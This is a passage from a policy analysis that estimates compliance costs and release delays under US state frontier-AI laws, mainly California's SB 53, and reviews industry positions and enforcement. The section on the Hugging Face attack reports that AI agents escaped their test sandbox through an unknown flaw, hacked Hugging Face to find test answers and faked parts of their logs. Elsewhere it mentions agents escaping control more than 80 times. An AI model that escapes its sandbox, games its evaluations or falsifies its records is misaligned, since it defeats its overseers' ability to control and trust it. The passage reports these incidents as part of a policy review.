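The leading developers are much larger than that. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Even if compliance cost ten times these estimates, it would take less than 0.02 percent of that revenue.

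### What the hours leave out

Money probably does not limit research at such a company, so any delay depends more on whose time compliance takes. If a developer has 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and they do all 2,810 hours of compliance work, it loses 0.14 percent of its research time. That is about half a day of progress a year if progress is proportional to hours worked. But if a ten-person team that tests models for dangerous capabilities does the work, that team loses 14 percent of its time, which would matter more, particularly if a launch were already waiting for its results.

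Some of this time is hard for outsiders to see. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) points out that companies need not report compliance costs separately when they are immaterial. If an engineer spends a week answering a regulator's questions, that week still appears in the accounts as research spending.

Rinehart's estimates cover paperwork and coordination much better than the tests that the paperwork describes. The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, is more useful for testing costs. It estimates the cost of the duties that the European Parliament wanted at the time to place on general-purpose models. It assumes that a developer would hire five extra full-time staff at San Francisco salaries, for three months if the model was trained with 10^24 operations and for more than five months if it was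 trained with 10^26. It also assumes that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the costs were:

- €644,000 for internal evaluations
- €410,000 for outside evaluations
- €360,000 for technical documents and a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company checks its own work

The total is about €1.4 million, which The Future Society puts at 0.07 percent of the investment needed to build the model. That percentage understates the relative cost, because the investment of almost €2 billion includes buying all the chips, which a company can reuse. The total is about 1 percent of the cost of renting the computing for one training run, calculated earlier as $139 million. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, and it called its figures rough. But its assumptions about staff are explicit,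 and doubling all of them would not make compliance a large part of a frontier developer's budget.

SB 53 prescribes no tests, so it could cost less than this, especially for a developer that already runs its own evaluations. Security costs are harder to estimate. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company might spend nothing extra, or it might spend a great deal to avoid publishing a weak plan.

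No one has published an estimate of the cost of legal caution either, and it could matter more than any of the tasks above. If nervous lawyers hold back a model that would have raised a $65 billion company's revenue by 5 percent, the company loses about $9 million in revenue each day, eight times the cost of 2,810 hours of work at $395 an hour. Based on these estimates, paperwork is unlikely to be a serious financial burden, but a law that costs little to comply with could still delay releases.

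### Outside audits and the EU Code of Practice

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so no developer has yet paid for one. The closest price evidence comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who define four levels of audit and give loose estimates of their prices, with what they call very high uncertainty:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated price |
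|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides; the best of current practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Sees more confidential material and looks at risks across the company | About $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Takes little on trust and, at level 4, can rule out serious deception by the company | Several million dollars a year |

The Illinois audit probably falls between the first two levels. The auditor must see unredacted documents, as in the second level, but has the narrower job of checking whether the developer complied with the act. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels infeasible for now, so Illinois audits are unlikely to reach them in 2028.

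The developer's staff must also prepare for the audit. Claude estimates that this would take 300 to 400 hours, which would cost $119,000 to $158,000 at $395 an hour. A plausible total is therefore $400,000 to a little over $1 million a year. The price could rise if few qualified firms exist when the audit requirement takes effect, and Brundage and colleagues list how to grow the auditing industry among the most urgent problems. The federal discussion draft of June 2026, which called for two audits a year, could have cost twice as much.

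The cost of complying with the European Union's Code of Practice is harder to find. The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the code gives no cost, and adds only that work on the gravest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The European Commission promised companies that sign the code a lighter administrative burden than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but it gave no figure. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the draft's most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies but did not estimate their cost.

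The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million is therefore the closest available substitute, although it predates the code. Developers that sell in Europe have to do much of this work regardless of what California decides, and the companies have said that state laws add little work.

Even a deliberately high estimate of compliance costs falls far short of a serious burden. Adding 2,810 hours at $395 an hour, The Future Society's full €1.4 million for each of six models a year, and a $5 million audit gives about $16 million, assuming $1.15 to the euro. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue and about 3 percent for one with $500 million. The smaller company's managers would notice the expense, but a company that small would be unlikely to train six frontier models in a year.

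### The 17 percent figure

People debating state laws also cite much larger numbers. In a *Fortune* commentary, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) cite "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. If that were true of a $139 million training run, the developer would spend almost $24 million on compliance, enough to pay for 30 full-time staff for a year at $395 an hour.

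But the 17% figure is for proposed European duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that assesses students, and not for training frontier models. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies calculated it for the European Commission in a study published in April 2021, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Wu and Liu give the example behind the percentage, a product that costs €170,000 to develop and €29,277 a year to keep compliant.

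The 17 percent figure spread after the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, applied it to AI investment in general. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* reported the center's finding that the law would also reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. CEPS objected within months. It wrote in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that it expected only about 10 percent of AI systems to be high-risk, and that the full 17 percent applied only to companies that met none of the requirements already. The cost would therefore be at most 1.7 percent of all AI investment.

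According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his figures by telling a reporter that he had included the cost of setting up a quality management system, and that the dispute was about how many AI systems would count as high-risk. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system and that counting its cost would be "misleading". Mueller had a point about companies that would be starting from nothing, but that does not justify applying 17 percent to every AI product, let alone to American frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still cited the figure, but as an upper limit and for the European law.

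### A self-driving start-up

Richardson and Tanenblatt open with PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up. They say it budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations but paid more than $344,000 for each deployment, and that it has since gone out of business. The numbers come from the paper by Wu and Liu, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive.

All three cases in that paper took place outside the United States. The $10,000 budget was for a pilot in a European city, where answering the authorities' questions took 400 working days instead of the expected 20 and cost $200,000. In Japan, the company spent $500,000 over two years to win officials' confidence. In China, it paid $300,000 a year for a test site because the rules were too vague for it to know what tests would be enough. The Chinese case seems to conflict with the commentary's claim that Chinese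 companies benefit from coherent national rules.

*Fortune* also published the claim that tripling fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. This result comes from a simulation by Wu and Liu, not from data on real companies. They assumed that a firm with $2 million in revenue saw its fixed costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. In the same simulation, the margin of a "tech giant" with $20 million in revenue fell only from 22 to 20 percent. A large frontier developer has at least $500 million in revenue, so the same $400,000 increase would reduce its margin by at most 0.08 percentage points.

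### The Colorado job losses

Advocates of preemption often cite a forecast that Colorado would lose 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion under its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by Frazier and Thierer, attributes the forecast to "an independent analysis", and a Colorado Sun opinion piece, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, repeated it in June 2026. The law addressed discrimination by automated systems that make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and it imposed no duties specific to frontier models.

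The forecast comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that generally favors lighter regulation. Its economists started with a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which found that the average venture capital deal in Europe raised 39.6 percent less money after the law took effect. They first assumed that growth in Colorado's venture investment would fall by the same proportion, and their model predicted 764 fewer jobs in 2030. Then they cut the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector by about 40 percent, which raised the predicted loss forty-fold, to 30,359 jobs. The European study does not show that a law that reduces the size of venture deals reduces a whole industry's growth by the same percentage.

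A second forecast, of about 40,000 lost jobs, comes from assuming that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including health care and finance. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, then treated a 1 percent loss of productivity as the institute's projection. Applying it to the whole country, they estimated up to 713,000 lost jobs. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, calculated that similar rules would cost Florida $38 billion.

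Nobody will be able to check the original forecast, because the law never took effect in the form the economists modeled. Xikis's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* describes how the Colorado Senate passed a narrower replacement in May 2026, weeks before SB 24-205 was due to begin. Neither the forecasts nor the 17 percent figure covers the cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law.

### How costs grow with each added state

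The patchwork argument is that even if one state law is cheap, fifty of them are not. Whether this is right depends mainly on how much of the work for each new law a company has already done for the others. Write *F* for the hours that the first law takes, *n* for the number of states, and *q* for the share of each later law's work that is new. If all the laws are equally demanding, the total is:

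hours = *F* × [1 + *q*(*n* − 1)]

With an invented but plausible *F* of 2,500 hours, the totals are:

| States with a law | 4% of the work is new | 25% is new | 100% is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3,750 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 8,125 | 25,000 |
| 50 | 7,400 | 33,125 | 125,000 |

Complying with fifty nearly identical laws would take less time than complying with three completely different ones. At $395 an hour, complying with fifty completely different laws would cost about $49 million a year, almost a tenth of the revenue of a company that had just become a large developer. The patchwork argument would be strong for that company, but the same cost would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue.

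The three existing frontier laws are much closer to the left side of the table. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the states deliberately coordinated them, since they share the same scope, definitions and main duties. A developer can use the same framework and transparency reports in all three states. New York adds a disclosure statement, a fee and a faster incident deadline, which might take another 100 hours. Illinois adds its own filing and the audit, which Claude estimates might take 400 to 500 hours of staff time. On these assumptions, the three laws together take about 3,100 hours, a quarter more than California's alone. The auditor's fee would probably exceed the cost of all the additional staff time.

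Crenshaw and Richards write that companies operating nationwide are in effect bound by the most restrictive state laws. If so, the cost depends mostly on the strictest law, and weaker laws in other states add little. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the GDPR.

This approach fails where laws require different things. Richardson and Tanenblatt give the example of hiring software, which must satisfy California's rules on records and bias testing, an impact assessment in Colorado under a law that has since been replaced, and a separate bias audit in New York City. A company cannot meet all three sets of requirements by following the strictest, because each law requires a different document about a different question. Frontier developers that sell such products, or chatbots for consumers, must also comply with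 such laws, and repealing SB 53 would not remove any of that work.

The frontier laws could also diverge. New York's oversight office can write its own rules, agencies in different states may interpret the same words differently, and the pending Michigan bill uses a different threshold. If ten states passed laws in which a quarter of the work was new, a developer would need about 8,100 hours a year instead of 2,500. The extra work is a reason to want one national standard, but at $395 an hour it would cost only about $2.2 million a year.

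Richardson and Tanenblatt make the strongest case for preemption on behalf of start-ups, which lack the legal departments of large companies. They write that fragmented state rules are "a manageable cost of doing business" for large companies. The heavier duties in the three frontier laws apply only to large companies, so this concession weakens the claim that those laws would let China catch up.

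## What the regulated companies say

Developers know better than anyone how long their own compliance work takes, but they mostly discuss it in public when they want something from a legislature. Their statements are therefore most useful when they weaken the company's own case, or when others can check them against what the company was doing at the time.

### Letters about SB 1047

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to California officials about SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, and took different sides. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", but objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, to a state agency's power over private auditors, and to short deadlines for incident reports. It wrote that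 even these burdens would probably be manageable if the state enforced the law with restraint.

A company that could live with SB 1047 should find the much lighter SB 53 easier. But Anthropic was describing the burden on "companies like ours," and its assessment may not apply to others. Anthropic already had a safety policy and spent heavily on safety research, while its letter noted that some competitors had no such policy and others were vague about theirs. Even a feasible burden could delay a release.

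OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that Washington should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might "simply not release models in California". According to Silicon Republic, Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing biological and nuclear risks. But it named no duty that would delay a model's release and gave no figure for cost or delay. OpenAI knew its own release schedule and had good reason to mention any such delay, so the omission is some evidence that it did not expect a large one.

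Two days later, people who had joined OpenAI to work on safety warned Newsom and legislative leaders in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that AI companies might create systems that pose "a risk of critical harms to society". Their warning is more about the need for a law than the burden it would impose.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. But Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted on X that California should probably pass the bill.

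Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that many start-ups and venture capitalists called the bill, SB 1047, an overreach for a technology still in its infancy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

### Positions on the three enacted laws

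By August 2025 OpenAI was asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal appears in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane also wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors with inconsistent standards.

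Two of OpenAI's remarks that month weaken this argument. Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", which implies that a company following the code would have little more to do to comply with California's rules. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) conceded that "Large firms can absorb those costs", though it said young companies often cannot. This concession is more persuasive than an endorsement would be, because OpenAI made it while arguing against state rules.

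OpenAI got part of what it wanted. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for the state law's requirements if they are at least as strict. The provision does not cover the European code.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. It contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, SB 1047. This was a harsher description of SB 1047 than in Anthropic's 2024 letter, which called the required safety plans "flexible policies". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the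 company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53. But a company can object through a trade group. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet in opposing the bill unless the legislature amended it.

The three groups' joint letter, which the committee quotes at length, is the most detailed list of industry objections to SB 53. They considered quarterly summaries of internal-use risks unnecessary. They wanted a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. None of these objections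 is about work a company must finish before releasing a model. The groups also cited DeepSeek in objecting that the bill left out small developers of capable models, but that is an argument for covering more companies.

The trade groups and the largest developers then disagreed over Illinois's SB 315. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill in 2026. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Requests from Anthropic and others shaped the amendments, which moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. New York legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern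 Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

OpenAI's position has changed the most. It earlier supported a different Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called this blanket support an oversight and said the company had never backed the liability shield. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. By September, Lehane (2026) was writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a statement that omits the company's earlier lobbying against SB 53.

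### What developers were already doing

Senator Scott Wiener agreed with Anthropic that SB 53 mostly wrote existing practice into law. A press release from his office describes the bill as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most important of these date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. All six American developers discussed here signed them, as did the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

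The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to assess severe risks before releasing a model and to protect unreleased weights. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, so the voluntary promise was stricter than the law on this point.

A comparison of each duty with earlier practice shows that the claim of existing compliance is only partly right:

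| Duty under SB 53 | Practice in 2024 and 2025 | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All six had published one by August 2025 | Yearly review, published reasons for changes, penalties for not following it |
| Publish a report with each release | Most issued system cards, with uneven content and timing | Minimum content and a deadline |
| Describe the role of outside evaluators | Some companies did so | A duty to disclose their role, but not to use them |
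| Protect unreleased weights | Promised in Seoul | A duty to describe the protections and follow them |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | No major developer published such assessments as of July 2025 | New, but confidential |
| Report critical safety incidents | Companies chose what to disclose | New, with deadlines of 15 days or 24 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | General labor law and company policies | An anonymous channel with monthly updates, and protection for reports of catastrophic danger |
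| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | General laws against deception | A specific ban, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

The claim is strongest for the frameworks and weakest for the last four rows. The trade groups argued that California already protected employees who report illegal conduct. But Newsom's expert group had pointed out that a company can create a danger by breaking its own safety policy without breaking any law, and SB 53 protects employees who report that danger. SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel, as the Assembly committee's analysis shows, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists the channel among the ways Illinois goes beyond California. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

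Anthropic went too far in its 2024 letter when it claimed that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans, because consumer protection law already prohibited deceptive claims. The new ban is narrower and makes it easier for the state to bring a case about a safety framework.

Of the four newest duties, only the ban on false statements is likely to affect a launch date. The summaries and incident reports do not delay a release, and a company needs to set up a reporting channel only once. But lawyers worried about false statements may want to read a system card more carefully before it is published. If the engineers finish the card on the morning of the launch, even a two-day legal review would delay the release.

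### When compliance is already voluntary

Even a developer that already does everything SB 53 requires loses some of its freedom to stop doing it. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that when Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance plan in December 2025, it wrote that commitments under the law "can't be abandoned quietly later".

Suppose a company tests each new model for 20 days, as its framework promises. Without the law, there is a 25 percent chance that managers would cut the tests to 10 days to keep up with a rival. If the law always prevented this, it would delay the average release by 2.5 days without requiring any new tests. If managers got around the law half the time by rewriting the framework, the average delay would be 1.25 days. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the law's delay should be measured against what the company would have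 done without it, which may differ from its current practice.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 relies on its warning that, without the law, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. If that is right, the law will burden companies more as competition intensifies, and the claim that they already comply describes only the initial burden. Anthropic also wrote that the law would create a level playing field. It would do so among the large American developers, but not between them and a Chinese developer whose models are below the threshold.

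A company can also lose some control over the meaning of its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Before SB 53, such a dispute would mainly have threatened the company's reputation, but now the attorney general can seek a penalty.

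Companies that had done less voluntarily have more to change. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Google had taken about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. Grok 4 was probably above SB 53's threshold, so under the law xAI would have had to write the card sooner or release the model later. The law could have delayed Grok 4 by up to six weeks if nobody had started the card before launch and it needed six weeks of work, or not at all if the staff just had no reason to hurry. A company that knows the deadline can plan for it when it prepares its next model.

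### Why companies support or oppose the laws

A large company may support a law because it burdens rivals more than itself. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules OpenAI wants could become a regulatory "moat" if they eventually applied to more companies. He said that extra staff, technology and review committees "slow down development", and that smaller developers would find these costs harder to bear. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

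The theory that AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors fits the existing laws poorly, because these laws exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from their heavier duties. Rivals that must meet those duties, such as Google and Meta, can afford them at least as easily as OpenAI can. Amodei, who seems to have anticipated the suspicion, told KQED that Anthropic did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", and praised SB 53 for distinguishing between large and small companies.

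Opponents have reasons to exaggerate. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, told Illinois senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. These start-ups are exempt, but Kudon argued that $500 million "is actually not that much money" as the industry grows, and that the law might also cover companies that adapt larger models. Schweikert reports no figures from him for either concern. His organization has an interest in stopping a law that might later expand, even if its members have little to fear from the current version.

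OpenAI has been open about another motive, which is to get one national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until Congress adopts the common version. Lehane warned that if states added too many other provisions, the resulting patchwork would divert developers' resources. A company with this goal might support a law that burdens it to avoid fifty different ones, or a much stricter one. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania raised the related worry that modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm".

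An endorsement therefore shows that a company expects a law's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, which may still include some delay. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a great deal if Chinese developers overtook them, so they would be unlikely to support laws they expected to delay them by months. They might accept a delay of a few days in return for a uniform standard or a better reputation. Their support is good evidence against the strong version of the race argument, but it doesn't rule out a small slowdown.

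OpenAI's change of position also has more than one possible explanation. It asked for a stricter SB 53 a month after its agents hacked Hugging Face, when it had an obvious reason to look responsible. But it had endorsed the Illinois bill before the hack, so the hack cannot explain the whole change. Lehane attributed OpenAI's new support for several other California bills to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

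OpenAI has made the clearest statement by a developer that safety measures slow research, but it was not describing a duty under current state laws. After the hack, it strengthened security and monitoring for models still in training and evaluation. It said that this took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the new safeguards use a meaningful amount of computing power. SB 53 does not require such monitoring, but OpenAI wants California to add a monitoring requirement and stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Those amendments could slow research directly, and they would be most expensive for developers that had not already built the safeguards.

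## What has happened since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, long enough to compare the predictions about it with what companies and regulators have done. The record is incomplete because California is still working out how to apply the law, and developers send much of the relevant information to the state confidentially.

### What developers published and reported

The law's publication requirements are the easiest to check. OpenAI published a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Both companies had published such cards before the law required them, so these cards are weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. Better evidence would be on-time cards from companies that used to publish them late, as xAI did with Grok 4.

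KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped such a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. SB 53 enforces only a company's current framework, so dropping these pledges reduces the delay the law can cause.

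California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries. In February it had not yet released its official reporting system and gave only contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a portal for both kinds of document, which the public can also use to report incidents.

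SB 53 exempts these filings from California's Public Records Act (statute text, Counsel Stack). The legislature and the governor can receive incident reports, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The public therefore cannot tell how many reports developers filed in 2026, and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If companies are not complying, the law's first year may provide little evidence of what full compliance would cost.

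The burden could also grow as the state makes its rules more specific. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat California as still at the beginning of that work. They discuss choices such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. They also want the state to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Some contributors to the report have since joined companies that the law regulates, and one now works at Cal OES. Governor Newsom has also signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

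SB 53's approach has some support among people who are usually wary of regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, where Rinehart also works, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His judgment suggests that some free-market analysts distinguish disclosure laws from stricter ones, but it is not a measurement of delay.

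### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its complaint against OpenAI less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI lacked the safeguards that the framework requires to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

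Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that GPT-5.3-Codex cannot. It also said the model's system card had clarified ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

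Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its claim that the model lacked autonomy is hard to verify. The company admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project countered that one of OpenAI's earlier, weaker models already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

The complaint remains an allegation. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Press accounts of his November lawsuit against OpenAI describe other incidents, not this release.

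SB 53 could have delayed this launch, because OpenAI had a finished model but faced a possible penalty for breaking a published promise. If OpenAI had accepted the Midas Project's reading, it would have had to build the safeguards or change its framework before the release. Instead, it launched the model with a clarification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as setting a very low floor. Other companies may have been more cautious, but this case suggests that the duty to follow a framework does not delay a developer that reads its own ambiguous promises in its own favor.

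### The Hugging Face attack

The incident-reporting duty had its hardest test in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED reports that the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the one service their test environment could use to fetch software. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

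Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An incident that causes no actual harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and the law excludes some deception of this kind during evaluations.

Under the state's reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to file a report about the best-known AI incident of the year. That reading is open to question, because the statute excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A regulator could therefore have argued that the exclusion did not apply, though it would also have had to show that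 the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

California sued OpenAI in November under laws older than SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta had been building his office's expertise through an AI oversight program since at least February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

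The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but a court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more to the company. Such an order could slow its research far more than a transparency report would. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

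Even earlier, in August, a coalition of other states demanded that OpenAI at least temporarily stop the testing activities that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama, a coalition member with no frontier AI law, then began investigating whether OpenAI had violated its consumer protection laws. These demands could have slowed OpenAI more directly than anything in SB 53, and repealing SB 53 would not remove the powers that back them.

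### Progress before and after January 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 12 points in the year after December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142. It then rose at a rate of about 17 points a year until September 2026, when Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 167 for OpenAI's new model. The frontier therefore advanced faster in the first nine months under SB 53 than in the year before.

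But this does not prove that the law had no effect. Every leading American developer became subject to SB 53 on the same day, so there is no control group to show how fast they would have advanced without it. Without the law, the rate might have been 18 points a year instead of 17.

Other forces, including huge investment, were also speeding up progress. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The article gives two conflicting comparisons for this sum. It describes it as about 90 percent of all American venture capital, and also as three times more than in all other states combined, which would be 75 to 80 percent.

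These investments are also some evidence against the prediction that state laws would drive investors away. About $183 billion went to two companies subject to SB 53's heaviest duties. Investors might have offered more without the law, but it did not leave these companies short of money.

The faster progress also makes a very long delay unlikely. At 17 points a year, the best score rose by about 12.75 points in nine months, or 274 days. Suppose that SB 53 delayed every release by 90 days. The 12.75 points would then represent only 184 days of progress, and without the law the rate would have been about 25 points a year. Other delays would imply these rates:

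| Delay to every release | Rate of progress without the law (points a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| 7 days | 17.4 |
| 30 days | 19 |
| 90 days | 25 |
| 180 days | 50 |

A 180-day delay is hard to believe, because it implies that progress would otherwise have reached four times its 2025 rate. A 30-day delay implies a much less surprising acceleration, and the index cannot rule it out.

### The smallest delay the index could show

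At 15 points a year, which is close to the average for the whole period, one point on the index represents about 24 days of progress:

365 ÷ 15 ≈ 24 days per point

A delay of a week would therefore lower the best score by only 0.29 points. Epoch re-estimates scores as it adds data, and its revisions can be larger than that. It gave o1 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one, a difference of 0.4 points, or about ten days of progress.

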